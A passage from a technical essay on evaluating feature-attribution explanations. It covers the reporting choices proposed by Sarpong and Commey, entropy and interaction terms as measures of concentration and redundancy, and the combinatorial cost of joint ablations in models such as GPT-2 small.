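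Edin and colleagues' two linear models are a simpler example. Their exact weights are equally true explanations and the same kind of claim, so a difference in the kind of claim can't explain the gap between their comprehensiveness scores. The score is biased as a measure of the explanation, but it is fine as a measure of how sharply the model reacts to removal.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reviewed 105 works and concluded that no method for assigning weights to features is free of assumptions. They want authors to state five choices where they apply: what counts as an absent feature, which reference input the method uses, what path it follows between that reference and the input being explained, which altered inputs it samples, and what quantity it distributes through the network. Those choices define the explanation. To separate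 the explanation's quality from the model's robustness, a study could also report the following.

1. **The claim.** State whether the explanation says that the output depends on the named parts, that they are enough, or that its weights predict the effects of removal.
2. **Prediction error.** Measure it over single and joint removals that nobody used to fit the explanation, and give the error of a simple rival, such as equal weights, for comparison.
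3. **A normalised removal score.** Use it to choose between explanation methods on the same model, with the result for random sets of the same size beside it.
4. **Concentration and redundancy.** Report these as properties of the model.
5. **The type of ablation.** Use at least two replacement values and report how far the results differ.

Entropy is a simple measure of concentration. Divide the size of each weight by the total to get shares p, then compute

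H = −Σ p × ln p

e^H can be read as an effective number of features. For Edin and colleagues' two linear models, it is 3.6 where the weight is spread out and 2.2 where it is concentrated. This accounts for the difference between the models without attributing it to a fault in either explanation. But the weights must be accurate, because a wrong explanation can make a concentrated model look spread out.

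Entropy also cannot detect redundancy. With equal weights, the OR and AND models both have an effective number of 2. The interaction term, which is the joint fall minus the sum of the single falls, does separate them, because it is +1 for OR and −1 for AND. A study should therefore report both entropy and the interaction term.

### What it costs

The number of possible removals doubles with each extra feature. Twenty words allow just over a million, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads allow more than 10⁴³. Testing only the 10,296 pairs of heads is feasible, but it misses redundancy among three or more. In the invented system with three refusal components, removing all three lowers refusals by 90 points, while a prediction based on single and pairwise effects gives a fall of only 9.

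Random sampling helps if there are few copies of the evidence. If each word has a 50% chance of removal, both members of a pair disappear in a quarter of the samples, but ten copies disappear together in only about one sample in a thousand. Comparisons with random sets also require more computation. Basu and Chakraborty's required 50 times as much, which took about 15 minutes per model and dataset on a single graphics card. For models with 70 billion parameters or more, they expect to need shortcuts that they have not yet validated, such as testing only a sample or stopping early.

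Joint removals also produce stranger inputs. Infidelity does not correct for this. It scores an explanation on how well it predicts whatever the model does, so an explanation could improve its score by describing the model's erratic behaviour on fragments of text. Testing several replacement values reveals some of this effect, and leaving out removals that no user would care about reduces it.

An explanation can also predict accurately but be too long to read. A complete table of removals and their results has no prediction error, but for 20 words it would have about a million rows. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the formula linking an explanation to the output should be about as simple as the reasoning we expect of the reader. They also plotted error against the number of concepts, and for two of the methods they tested, the error fell and then levelled off, which gives a natural point to stop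 adding concepts. A study could do the same with interaction terms and report how much error remains at a length people can read.

Even a perfect prediction score doesn't show whether a part is a duplicate in use or an idle backup. In both cases, performance falls by 0 when either part is ablated alone and by 1 when both are ablated. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to measure what each part contributes in the intact model, or use denoising.
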